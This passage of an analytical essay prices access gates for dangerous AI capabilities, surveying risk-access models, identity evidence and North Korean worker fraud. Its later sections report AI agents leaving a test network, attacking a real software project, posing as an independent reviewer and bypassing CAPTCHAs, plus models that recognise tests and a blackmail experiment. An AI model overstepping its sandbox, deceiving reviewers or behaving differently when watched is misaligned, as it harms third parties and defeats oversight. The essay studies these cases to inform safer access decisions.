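With a token, the next applicant is hostile and gets in with probability q × a₀, so the expected harm is qa₀H. With a gate, it is qa₁H. The gate therefore prevents q(a₀ − a₁)H of harm per applicant. In return, the operator spends k on every applicant, hostile or not. The gate also turns away some legitimate applicants whom the token would have let in, at an expected cost of (1 − q)(r₁ − r₀)V. The gate is worth having when

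q(a₀ − a₁)H > k + (1 − q)(r₁ − r₀)V

Dividing both sides by q(a₀ − a₁) gives the break-even harm:

H* = [k + (1 − q)(r₁ − r₀)V] / [q(a₀ − a₁)]

Break-even harm is the gate's cost per applicant divided by the number of wrongful unlocks it prevents per applicant, which gives the cost of preventing one wrongful unlock. If the gate lets in hostile applicants as often as the token does, it prevents no wrongful unlocks, and no amount of harm justifies it.

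The operator should count all the harm and benefit that the access makes possible until it ends. H covers whatever a hostile user does before somebody notices, and V covers the legitimate work done over the same period. V also includes benefits to people other than the applicant, most of which the price of a subscription would leave out. For example, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) warns that broad restrictions could penalise a large community of well-meaning hackers who would otherwise make software safer, including open-source software that anyone can use.

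Delay and set-up costs belong in the calculation too. If a two-week wait costs each applicant $50, the operator can add $50 to k. A gate that costs $1 million to build adds $100 per applicant if 10,000 people apply, but $2,000 if only 500 do.

### A worked example

The numbers in the table are invented. Out of 1,000 applicants, one is hostile. Checking everybody costs $200,000, and the gate refuses about 50 legitimate applicants whom the token would have admitted, which loses another $100,000 of value. This $300,000 reduces the hostile applicant's chance of getting in from 90% to 20%, which prevents 0.7 wrongful unlocks on average. Preventing one wrongful unlock therefore costs about $430,000. This is the break-even harm, above which the gate is worth its cost.

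Suppose instead that the gate still admits 85% of hostile applicants, perhaps because reviewers approve any application that looks complete. The cost and the procedure for honest applicants stay the same, but the gate prevents only 0.05 wrongful unlocks per 1,000 applicants, so the break-even harm rises to about $6 million. An operator that budgets carefully for k but never estimates a₁ could easily misjudge the break-even harm by a factor of ten. To estimate a₁, it has to find out how well its evidence separates hostile applicants from honest ones.

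A hardened token is a cheaper improvement. Suppose it reduces a hostile applicant's chance of unlocking the capability to 60%, costs $20 per applicant and wrongly refuses another 0.5% of legitimate applicants. It is worth its cost once the harm per wrongful unlock exceeds about $100,000.

An operator that could harden its tokens should compare the gate with a hardened token. The gate's added benefit is then the further reduction from 60% to 20%. It costs an extra $180 for checking and about $90 in refusals, so the full gate is worth its cost only if the harm is at least about $675,000. If the harm is $500,000, the gate is better than a plain token, but the hardened token is better still.

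The 60% figure is based on the assumption that some hostile users arrive with stolen tokens, which short expiry and binding often make useless. If all hostile users open their own accounts instead, hardening stops none of them, and the gate is again worth its cost from about $430,000. The rule also leaves out accidents by honest users, such as the deletion at PocketOS. Narrow scope prevents some of these accidents, so a hardened token may be worth buying at a lower amount than the example suggests.

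### When to offer the capability to nobody

An operator can also withhold the capability altogether. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes how a developer that can't give different users different access must either deploy a dual-use model and risk misuse or withhold it and deny everyone the benefits. A gate is one way to avoid this choice, but it has to be better than both alternatives.

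In the invented example, withholding the capability loses about $2,000 in value per applicant and prevents all the added harm. The next table adds up the expected costs of harm, checking and refusals for each option, assuming a plain token turns away no legitimate applicants.

| Harm per wrongful unlock | Plain token | Hardened token | Gate | Access for nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | **$45** | $60 | $310 | $2,000 |
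| $500,000 | $450 | **$330** | $400 | $2,000 |
| $2 million | $1,800 | $1,230 | **$700** | $2,000 |
| $10 million | $9,000 | $6,030 | $2,300 | **$2,000** |

The gate is the cheapest option when the harm is between about $675,000 and $8.5 million. Above that, the expected harm from the 20% of hostile applicants who still get in exceeds the benefit from honest applicants. The upper limit depends heavily on V. Access to a model that finds dangerous flaws in widely used software could be worth far more than $2,000, so the operator could justify offering access at a much higher level of harm.

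The gate that admits 85% of hostile applicants is never the best choice here. It becomes a better choice than the plain token at $6 million, but at that point withholding the capability from everyone is better than either. A weak gate may therefore lead an operator to release a capability it should have withheld.

Developers may eventually be able to unlock one area of knowledge at a time, as Wybitul proposed. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* tests GRAM, a method that isolates four such areas in a model with 800 million parameters, which is small by current standards. If GRAM works as well in large models, it would reduce H, because a wrongful unlock would give access to only one area.

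### IBM's attempt to price each access

Researchers at IBM and the US Department of Defense tried to quantify access risk. They wanted to replace the rule that governments use for classified documents, which gives each document a sensitivity level and each reader a clearance level, and bars readers from opening anything above their own level. *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2007) argued that this rule was too rigid for emergencies, so organisations made exceptions outside it and lost track of the risk. The rule also treated cleared readers as safe, although people with high clearances were responsible for most leaks.

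Their model calculates the risk of each request as the probability of a leak multiplied by the damage it would do. Damage rises tenfold with each sensitivity level in their example. To estimate the probability, the model first calculates a "temptation index" from the document's level (o) and the reader's (s):

TI = 10^(o − s) / (11 − o)

It then converts the index into a probability of a deliberate leak:

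P = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − TI))

For a reader with level 5 clearance, the probability of a deliberate leak is about 6% for a level 5 document, 27% for level 6 and almost 100% for level 7. The level 6 document is also ten times as valuable as the level 5 document, so the expected loss is about 48 times as high. The full model adds the risk that the reader leaks something by accident, which the organisation tolerates more readily if the reader needs the information.

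The system then places the request on a scale with two boundaries. It allows requests below the "soft" boundary and refuses those above the "hard" one. In between, it grants access with precautions, such as closer auditing or a restricted computing environment, and deducts the excess risk from the reader's risk budget. Together, the readers' budgets cap the risk that the organisation takes. A level 5 reader, who could never see the level 6 document under the old rule, might now decide that it was worth part of their budget.

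This avoids having to estimate V. Readers with limited budgets have a reason to spend them where access helps most, so the organisation doesn't need to know what each document is worth to each reader. It works less well for strangers, because a hostile applicant would spend a whole budget on the most damaging request available and wouldn't care about a poor performance review.

The probabilities are the weak part of the model. Cheng and colleagues admit that they are guesses, but argue that every access policy is a guess about the future and that it is better to guess openly. That is a fair reason to write the numbers down, but it doesn't make them accurate. In their example, even the most trusted reader has a 4.7% chance of leaking the least sensitive document, because the curve they chose never goes lower. Their prototype of the model showed that a computer could apply the formulas, but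 not that the formulas predicted leaks.

In *Risk Based Access Control with Uncertain and Time-Dependent Sensitivity*, Clark, Tapiador and colleagues later tried to represent the uncertainty by replacing the fixed levels for documents and readers with probability distributions that could change over time. The target of an air strike, for instance, is much more sensitive an hour before the strike than an hour after. H can also change over time, as when an exploit loses most of its value once everyone has installed the patch.

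Another proposal let employees trade a fixed supply of risk tokens. Agrawal (2009), in *A New Schema for Security in Dynamic Uncertain Environments*, reports that in simulations such a market capped the organisation's total damage while letting people use information that the old rule would have denied them. But the cap is only as reliable as the risk estimate for each request. Agrawal says a working system would still need, among other things, a way to detect leaks and methods for estimating the risk and benefit of each access. Operators of AI models lack much of this information today.

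### How much security is worth buying

Economists have approached the problem from the budget side. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, ask how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. The firm starts with a probability v that an attack would succeed. Spending z reduces this to S(z, v). If L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance of an attack, the net benefit of the spending is

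[v − S(z, v)]L − z

The term in brackets plays the same role as a₀ − a₁. Each further dollar buys a smaller reduction, so the firm should stop spending when the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss.

In one of their examples, a firm faces an expected loss of $400,000, and its first $100,000 of spending halves the chance of a breach. Its total cost falls to $300,000, made up of $100,000 in spending and $200,000 in remaining expected loss. A second $100,000 reduces the chance only to a third of the original, which raises the total cost to about $333,000. The firm should therefore spend $100,000, or 25% of its original expected loss.

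For two broad families of curves relating security spending to the chance of a breach, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. This became a well-known rule of thumb. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, other mathematicians have since extended it to many more curves. It doesn't hold for every curve, however. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed a case that meets all the original conditions and justifies spending close to 50% of the expected loss. After relaxing one technical condition, Willemson could get arbitrarily close to 100%.

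An operator shouldn't use the 37% figure as a ceiling on the cost of an access gate, because the proof assumes that the firm already has some security and can add more in small amounts, with no new fixed costs. A gate comes in larger pieces, since an operator can't buy part of an identity check. In the invented example with a harm of $700,000, the gate is the cheapest option even though checking and refusals cost about 48% of the loss expected with a plain token.

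The model also assumes a single decision, one threat whose frequency the firm can't influence, and a risk-neutral firm, meaning one that cares only about the average result. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national or public assets, which are much of what worries people about exploit-writing and biology models.

Their other finding applies better to access gates. In one of the two families, the firm should spend nothing on protecting extremely vulnerable information, because no affordable measure would make much difference. In their example, so many people know about the planned sale of part of a company that monitoring employees would hardly help. The value of the spending depends on how much harm it prevents, however large the original danger. The same reasoning counts against a costly gate for a capability that hostile applicants can easily get by another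 route.

### Deciding without knowing how many applicants are hostile

An operator rarely knows q, because some of the people it refused may have been honest and some of the criminals it approved may never be caught. The result is very sensitive to q. In the example, the gate's break-even harm against a plain token falls to about $43,000 if 1% of applicants are hostile and rises to $4.3 million if 0.01% are.

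The operator can instead assume a level of harm and solve for q. At $5 million per wrongful unlock, the gate is better than the hardened token if more than about one applicant in 7,400 is hostile. If more than about one in 590 is hostile, the operator should withhold the capability. The operator may be fairly confident that the true figure lies between those two, even without knowing where.

A similar method helped with a decision about identity documents at the US border. The government wanted to require stronger documents from people entering by land from elsewhere in the Western Hemisphere, but nobody could say how many attacks the rule would prevent. LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, therefore calculated how much the rule would have to reduce expected terrorism losses to cover its cost. With expected losses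 of $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, the required reduction was between 7% and 13%. If the true losses were half as large, it was between 14% and 26%.

A break-even figure shows officials what the rule must achieve, but not whether it will. Someone who thinks better documents would stop one attack in five can support the rule without knowing the exact level of risk, while someone who thinks they would stop one in 50 can oppose it. The two then know they disagree about how well the documents work, and can look for evidence on that.

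The operator can also use a different q for different groups. A security firm that has been a customer for five years probably poses less risk than an account opened yesterday, so a check that is worthwhile for the new account may be wasteful for the firm. But the operator shouldn't estimate q for an open service from the people who apply to a gated one. The gate may have deterred hostile people who would have signed up for a token, so an estimate based on its applicants would miss part of the gate's benefit.

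### Attackers who choose their route

The operator has to count every way in when estimating a₁, because an attacker who fails at the gate can try something else. Suppose the gate admits 20% of hostile applicants, and half of those it refuses get in later with a borrowed login. The true a₁ is then 20% plus half of the remaining 80%, or 60%. The gate's break-even harm against a plain token more than doubles, to about $1 million. The gate also stops no more hostile applicants than the hardened token does, and its checks cost ten times as much.

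The outsiders who gained access to Mythos Preview reportedly came through a contractor's environment, so a stricter review of partners might have made no difference. An operator should usually spend its next dollar on closing the easiest route in, which may have little to do with applications. Closing that route also makes the gate more valuable, because fewer of the people refused can get around it. Valuing each measure separately can therefore make both look useless when the two together would be worthwhile.

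Attackers may also move to another operator. LaTourrette and Willis point out that protecting one kind of target can lead terrorists to choose a less protected one, which transfers the risk without reducing it. An operator that counts only misuse of its own service would record an attacker's move to another service as a success. But the gate has prevented harm to society only if the attacker gives up, takes longer or has to use a worse tool.

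The threat can also change quickly. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) extends the earlier model to attacks that come in bursts, for instance after the discovery of a new vulnerability. Each attack temporarily raises the chance of another. In the paper's simulations, a defender who adjusts spending as attacks arrive does significantly better than one who fixes a plan at the start. This suggests calculating a gate's break-even harm with both a normal q and an emergency one, and deciding beforehand which extra checks to switch on.

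All of this assumes the operator can roughly predict how attackers will respond. If it can't, a calculated a₁ has little value, and the operator would learn more by paying skilled people to try to get in by any route they like.

### Rare disasters in the average

H is an average, so a few extreme cases can dominate it. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 wrongful unlocks do $10,000 of harm each, and the other one does $1 billion. In the invented example, the typical harm justifies only a plain token, but the average is about $1 million, which justifies a gate. If only one wrongful unlock in 10,000 does $1 billion of harm, the average falls to about $110,000, which barely justifies a hardened token.

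An operator can't tell from past incidents which of these is right. Even at the higher rate, there is about a 90% chance that 100 wrongful unlocks would include no disaster. An operator that had studied only those 100 would estimate the average harm at $10,000, a hundred times too low.

Expert judgement is least reliable for quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage done. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would change each part of an attack. Their estimates varied much more for these quantities than for probabilities, which can't go above 100%. They also varied more as the AI's assumed abilities increased. The paper advises against using its exact figures for decisions yet.

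An operator can calculate H with and without the extreme cases. If the gate is justified even without them, the operator needn't settle the argument about disasters. If the decision depends on them, the operator should not rely on the average alone. Gordon and Loeb note that the best level of spending is higher for a risk-averse decision-maker, and Cheng and colleagues suggest considering how widely the loss might vary as well as its expected value.

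A limit on the chance of disaster may be more useful than either. With 10,000 applicants, the example has 10 hostile ones, of whom nine get in with a plain token and two with the gate. If one wrongful unlock in 1,000 leads to disaster, the chance of a disaster is about 0.9% with the token and 0.2% with the gate. Somebody then has to decide whether one in 500 is acceptable, which can't be worked out from the inequality. If the disaster could kill millions of people, no plausible value of V for a single applicant would make the answer obvious. Cheng and colleagues set a similar limit in their model, a level of sensitivity above which they thought a machine shouldn't make the decision.

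### Harm to people who don't decide

The inequality counts everyone's gains and losses, but the operator bears only some of them. Suppose a wrongful unlock does $2 million of harm, and the operator pays 10% of that through lawsuits and lost business. Suppose also that wrongly refusing someone loses $2,000 of value, but only $200 of that is the operator's profit. For the operator, the gate then costs about $210 per applicant and is worth adding only if each wrongful unlock would cost the operator at least $300,000. The operator expects to lose $200,000, so it hardens its tokens and doesn't add the gate. If everyone's losses were included, the gate would be clearly better.

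The bias can also go the other way. If one embarrassing story would cost the company $5 million, it may install a gate to prevent misuse that would do only $100,000 of harm to others. Honest applicants then have to spend time and hand over documents to protect the company's reputation.

This problem mostly doesn't arise in either earlier model, because the same organisation bears the loss and controls the spending. A bank guarding its trading secrets can use its own estimate of the damage. An AI company whose model might help someone attack a hospital can't, because the patients' losses don't appear in its accounts. It would have to include those losses deliberately, or a law would have to make it pay for them.

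Even a public authority can overlook some of the people an attack would harm. LaTourrette and Willis assessed a government rule using loss estimates from a model built for insurers. The model excluded government property, injuries to people who weren't employees, and indirect economic losses. Including these would have made the rule easier to justify. The result also depended on how they valued deaths and injuries. Counting only the cost of an injury gave a lower loss than counting what people would pay to avoid it, so the rule had to prevent a larger share of attacks to justify its cost.

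Even when an operator includes everyone, the inequality lets many small savings outweigh a severe loss to someone else. Ten thousand applicants who each save $200 save $2 million in total, whether the harm on the other side is a company's downtime or a patient's death. Someone who thinks it is wrong to expose people to such a risk for others' convenience would reject the trade even if every estimate were correct.

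## How well the evidence separates safe applicants from unsafe ones

The worked example assumed that a gate admits 20% of hostile applicants. The actual figure depends on how much harder the evidence is for hostile applicants to produce than for honest ones, so an operator can't simply choose it. A long application form, for example, may be equally easy for both.

### The likelihood ratio

Suppose 100,000 people apply and 100 of them (0.1%) are hostile. The gate passes 20% of hostile applicants and 95% of legitimate ones, so it admits 20 hostile people and 94,905 legitimate ones. About 0.02% of those admitted are hostile, compared with 0.1% of applicants.

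The *likelihood ratio* of a check is the share of unsafe applicants who pass it divided by the share of safe applicants who do. Here it is 20% divided by 95%, or about 0.21. The operator can use it to update the odds that an applicant is hostile:

odds after passing = odds before × likelihood ratio

In the example, odds of 1 to 999 become about 1 to 4,745. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the operator learns nothing from the check. A ratio above 1 means hostile applicants pass more often than honest ones.

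The ratio doesn't depend on how many applicants are hostile, so an operator can study it without knowing q. It does vary with who the hostile applicants are. A passport check might stop nearly every hostile teenager but hardly any spies, and its ratio would then be close to 0 for the teenagers and close to 1 for the spies.

The same gate refuses 80 hostile applicants and 4,995 honest ones, so more than 98% of the applicants it refuses are honest. An operator shouldn't treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, and has good reason to let refused applicants offer other evidence.

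### Three documents from one stolen identity

An operator might try to improve this gate by adding two more checks. If each of the three checks independently stops 80% of hostile applicants, only 0.8% get through all three.

Suppose the operator asks for a driving licence, a bank statement and a clean criminal record, and anyone with a good stolen identity can supply all three. If 20% of hostile applicants have such an identity and the other 80% fail every check, the gate admits 20% of hostile applicants, the same share it would admit if it asked for only one of the documents.

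Honest applicants are worse off because each added check can wrongly reject them. If each check independently rejects 5% of them, only about 86% pass all three. The likelihood ratio rises from 0.21 to 0.23, so the longer procedure is slightly worse than the single check. An operator who assumed the checks were independent would estimate that one in 107,000 admitted applicants is hostile, when the true figure is one in 4,300.

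An operator can test whether two checks are independent by asking what an impostor would need to pass both. If one theft or one lie is enough, the second check adds very little.

### The engineer KnowBe4 hired

*How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (Sjouwerman, 2024) describes how KnowBe4, a company that trains employees to recognise online deception, mistakenly hired such a worker as a software engineer in 2024. The company held four video interviews and confirmed each time that the person on screen matched the photo in the application. It also checked references and ran a background check, which came back clear.

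KnowBe4 then sent the new engineer a laptop, which began loading malware as soon as it arrived. Security software flagged the activity at 9:55 pm on 15 July. The engineer told the security team that the cause might be a router guide they were following to fix a slow connection, said they couldn't take a call, and then stopped replying. The team isolated the laptop at about 10:20 pm. The engineer turned out to be a North Korean worker using an American's stolen identity, and the photo was a stock picture altered with AI. KnowBe4 lost no data, partly because it gives new employees no access to its live systems.

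The background check accurately described the American whose identity the worker had stolen. Interviewers compared the worker's face with a photo the worker had supplied. Nothing connected that face to the American, so the checks together established little more than one of them would have. KnowBe4 later concluded that its background check had been inadequate, because the names used were inconsistent, and that companies shouldn't rely on email references alone.

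North Korea runs such schemes on a large scale. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* puts their revenue at nearly $800 million in 2024. In October 2026, the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* warned of thousands of these workers. Volz's *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream* reports that the security firm CrowdStrike found an average of two new cases a day in September. An FBI official said in July that the bureau had just found a North Korean IT worker working for the US government. Federal News Network's *FBI investigating North Korean remote IT staffer working for US agency* (2026) reports that experts thought the worker was probably a contractor, since federal employees go through much stricter checks.

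These figures don't give a likelihood ratio, because nobody knows how many North Korean applicants employers turned away. But they matter to any AI developer that approves whole organisations. If one of these workers already works at an approved testing firm, they may get access to exploit-writing because of the firm's good reputation. Anthropic requires background checks for staff in its higher tiers, but the North Korean worker KnowBe4 hired as an engineer had passed a background check.

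### What NIST's identity levels resist

NIST designed its three identity levels to withstand increasingly capable impostors. Temoshok and colleagues list the threats each level addresses beyond those covered by the level below.

| Level | Attacks it should limit | Other threats it should protect against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attacks that scale easily, such as automated sign-ups | Invented identities and stolen personal details |
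| 2 | Large-scale and targeted attacks | Basic forgery, stolen documents and social engineering (tricking people into helping) |
| 3 | More sophisticated attacks | Advanced forgery, theft, more advanced social engineering, and people later denying that they enrolled |

NIST also grades identity documents. "Fair" evidence comes from an issuer that follows formal procedures to check identities, such as a bank or a mobile phone company. For "strong" evidence, a regulator or other publicly accountable body must oversee the issuer's written procedures, and the document must include a photo or other biometric. For "superior" evidence, the issuer must also have enrolled the person in a supervised session and signed the data cryptographically, so that an operator can detect any change to it.

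A Level 2 check might have stopped KnowBe4's impostor, because applicants have to show that they are the rightful owner of the document, but it wouldn't have stopped Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, who used his own. The Justice Department's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud* reports that Vong showed his driver's licence and US passport to the head of a Virginia technology company during a video interview in March 2023. The company hired him for a contract with the Federal Aviation Administration, and the agency authorised him to receive an identity card for government buildings and systems. Vong then installed remote-access software on his work laptop so that a man in China, probably a North Korean, could do the job.

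Vong used his real identity, but his CV falsely claimed a degree and 16 years' experience. An earlier interview should have exposed this, but Fortune reports that, according to court records, investigators believe screenshots from the two interviews show different people, so the company had apparently tested one man's skills and checked another man's passport. Vong obtained jobs at at least 13 companies, which paid him over $970,000 in total, and received a 15-month prison sentence.

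Even meeting the applicant in person doesn't rule out this kind of fraud. The FBI warns that North Korean workers now pay Americans to attend interviews and provide fingerprints for them. VOA's *DOJ charges 14 in North Korean IT worker scheme* describes an indictment alleging that conspirators told an accomplice in Ohio to hire an actor for an in-person interview. Still, a face-to-face check makes the fraud more expensive and risky, because the conspirators have to find and pay someone local who could report them.

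### Five tests for a piece of evidence

An operator can ask five questions about anything an applicant submits. How hard would it be to fake? Can somebody the applicant doesn't control confirm it? Does it belong to the person or organisation that will use the capability? Is it recent enough? Does it bear on what the applicant intends to do?

| Evidence | Cost to fake | Independence from the applicant | Link to the applicant | Age | Relevance to intent |
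|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document | High to forge well, lower to borrow | High if the issuer confirms it | Good in person, weaker by video | Stays useful for years | Very little |
| Company registration | Low | High, but registries may check little | Weak unless the company confirms who is applying | A longer history is better | Very little |
| Professional certificate | Low for a forged copy, high for the skill | High if the issuer lists it | Good if the examiner checked identity | Skills fade slowly | Very little |
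| Security audit | Fairly high | Moderate, since the applicant usually pays the auditor | Good for the organisation, weak for each employee | Can soon be out of date | None, but relevant to theft |
| Stated purpose | Almost nothing | None until someone else confirms it | Depends on who will do the work | Can change the next day | High, if true |

The weak point of an identity document is often its link to a live person, especially over video. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026) describes hackers who played recordings of earlier victims in fake video meetings to convince new victims they were talking to someone they knew. The hackers stole more than $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months. They controlled the meeting software, so the trick might not work on an operator's own identity check, but it is a reason not to approve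 someone just because a colleague recognised them on a call.

A company can be registered without doing any business. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a group that used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies. Two of its members set up shell companies with no employees or operations so that the workers would appear to belong to legitimate US businesses. The scheme lasted about three years, so its organisers could easily have waited for a registration to be a year old. Bank statements might not have exposed them either, because millions of dollars from real American companies had passed through the accounts.

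Professional certificates are weak evidence of intent, because some of the most dangerous applicants are highly skilled. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), issued jointly with other governments, says that many of these workers have high-level technical skills. Sjouwerman notes that they do the work they are paid for. Suppose 60% of hostile applicants and 50% of small, honest testing firms can produce a certain certificate. Holding it is then slight evidence that an applicant is hostile, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Requiring it would exclude 40% of the hostile applicants and 50% of the honest firms, so the requirement would be worth keeping only to prevent accidents.

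A security audit helps the operator judge how easily a thief could steal an applicant's access, but it isn't evidence of the applicant's intent, since a hostile intelligence service might pass it more easily than a small hospital.

An applicant's stated purpose is the easiest evidence to invent, but an operator can make lying harder by asking for details that somebody else can confirm. If a tester says a client has hired them, the operator can call the client on a number from its public website, since an accomplice may answer a number the applicant supplies. The operator can also record the purpose and compare it with how the applicant later uses the capability.

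Some of the best evidence is in the operator's own records. The FBI's joint alert lists warning signs such as several accounts created with the same identity document, or accessed from the same internet address. Applicants can't edit these records, and may not know what the operator looks for. Honest colleagues may share an office connection, so a shared address is a better reason to ask questions than to refuse. The FBI says that no single sign is reliable and recommends several layers of checks, which it calls "identity in depth". The layers help most when a fraudster would need a different method to beat each one.

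### Test results as evidence about AI models

An AI model can also be an applicant, for example when a company decides whether to let it work on live systems. The company can't check the model's past jobs, but it can test the model's behavior many times. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case. They work with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models.

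A clean test result puts an upper limit on how often a model is likely to misbehave, but that limit is above zero. A model that misbehaved in 1% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 runs without an incident. If an agent with that 1% rate did 10,000 tasks a day, it would misbehave about 100 times a day. This calculation holds only if the tests resemble the real work.

Testing a model has one advantage over vetting a person because a result for one copy applies to every identical copy. But an agent also has instructions and tools, which can change what it does. A company that tests a model without internet access learns little about how an agent built on it will behave with access.

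AISI found this kind of behaviour in July 2026. It ran 122 test attempts with seven models on simulated company networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents had access to the open internet and some safety filters were off, so that AISI could see what the models could do. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of the attempts. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

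In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent left the simulated network and submitted malicious code to a real software project. It then created another account, posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for its own code. The project's developer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The developer's review was a small evidence-based gate, and the agent had tried to get through it with a fake reference. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol passed four CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out automated programs, while opening accounts with six internet services. Evidence that would take a person time and effort to fake may take an AI agent almost none, so operators should reconsider any check that relies on that effort to deter fakes.

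### Models that notice the test

A test can separate safe models from unsafe ones only if the unsafe ones sometimes fail it. A model that can recognise a test may behave well during it and differently afterwards. An unsafe model that recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those will pass at least 90% of the time. If a safe model passes 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 0.95, and the operator learns almost nothing from a pass. Running more tests won't help much if the model recognises them all by the same clue.

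AISI's October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examined why Mythos 5 had attacked the software project. The researchers gave the model a summary of its work so far, then either let it continue or asked whether an attack would be harmful. In some versions, they edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This didn't reduce the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). The model often agreed that an attack would do harm, and then attacked when allowed to continue.

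Here, believing it was being tested seems to have made Mythos 5 behave worse. In its reasoning, the model wrongly concluded that real targets were simulated, but it never made the opposite mistake. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning a bias towards a conclusion that lets the model continue its task. Clear statements that the target was real didn't stop the attacks, so the model's belief may have served more to justify them than to cause them.

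The same experiments are a reason not to rely on what a model says about itself. When asked whether an attack would be harmful, Mythos 5 gave a good answer, but the answer didn't predict what it would do. The question was rather like asking a human applicant to state their purpose.

AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less often in these replays and more often said that they were being tested. They may be safer, or they may be better at recognising tests, and AISI can't tell which from the attack rate alone.

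*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The replays started from one particular point in the original transcript, so 83% isn't an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would attack someone during ordinary work. The comparison is still useful because the models faced similar conditions and behaved very differently.

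Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In 2025, AISI criticised many studies of scheming (a model secretly pursuing aims its developers don't want) for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* gives the example of an Anthropic experiment in which models blackmailed a fictional employee. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and kept removing the models' other options until they got it. They defended the experiment as a demonstration of what a model could do under certain conditions, which is fair. But a result like this is weak grounds for refusing a model access to ordinary work, because without a control condition nobody knows how often a safe model would fail the same test.

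### OpenAI's review before each stage

A *safety case* is an argument, based on such evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI introduced safety cases and began requiring a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and again before release. A model can cause problems well before its public release. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

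Reviewing a model at each stage lets OpenAI collect evidence in a more controlled setting before giving more people access. During research, most of the evidence has to come from tests. Staff use can then show how the model behaves during real work, which looks less like a test, and the review before release can take that evidence into account. This only works if someone examines what happened during staff use and is willing to delay the release.

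The evidence required should also depend on what the model can do. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that in August, OpenAI described its earlier safety framework, written mostly in December 2023, as obsolete for models that can hack autonomously. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, said the company's requirements for safe development vary with the level of risk.

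OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, lists several sources of evidence for its risk assessments, including model evaluations, outside research, expert advice, experience with earlier models and investigations of serious incidents. Outside research and expert advice can provide evidence the company didn't produce. But OpenAI runs many of the tests, chooses what goes into the argument and benefits from releasing the model. A safety case built mainly on the developer's own results therefore lacks some independence, as a CV does.

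According to the campaign site Not For Private Gain (2026), Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models. This is some evidence that the committee doesn't approve everything automatically, though an outsider can't tell how many other models it should have delayed.

### The case for verifiable evidence

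A government can have the same problem when it assesses models. In June 2026, an executive order set up a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cybersecurity. If a model crosses a threshold, the government asks participating developers for access up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people shouldn't have to accept such decisions on "institutional faith". The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and also decides whether each model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Because the order also gives no criteria for becoming a trusted partner, a company can't show that it qualifies, and nobody else can check whether officials chose well.

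The Federation proposes that research centres that already work for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while cleared federal agencies still make the final decision. The centres don't depend on money from AI developers, so they would have no financial stake in the result. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what each organisation does. The Federation accepts that outside assessment would take more time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have contracts, staff and secure facilities.

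The argument is strongest where several decisions rely on one institution's judgement. If three AI developers each admit a company because the government has named it a trusted partner, all three are relying on the same check, as with the operator who had three documents from one stolen identity. With published criteria, each developer could check the company for itself.

The public couldn't examine classified results, so it would still have to trust that the assessors had done their work properly. The research centres depend on the government for their contracts, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the agencies whose standards they were checking.

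## Gates that look rigorous but approve without checking

An open procedure can be almost as hard to judge as a classified one, because a careful review and a review that would have approved any request can both produce a thick file of forms and certificates.

A *rubber-stamp gate* approves unsafe applicants about as often as safe ones, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. An unsafe applicant is one the operator would refuse if it knew the truth. A gate can have a long form, a costly review and many refusals and still be a rubber stamp.

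The approval rate is the easiest figure to find, but it is a poor guide to whether a gate actually checks applicants. Suppose 10,000 people, 10 of them hostile, apply to each of three gates.

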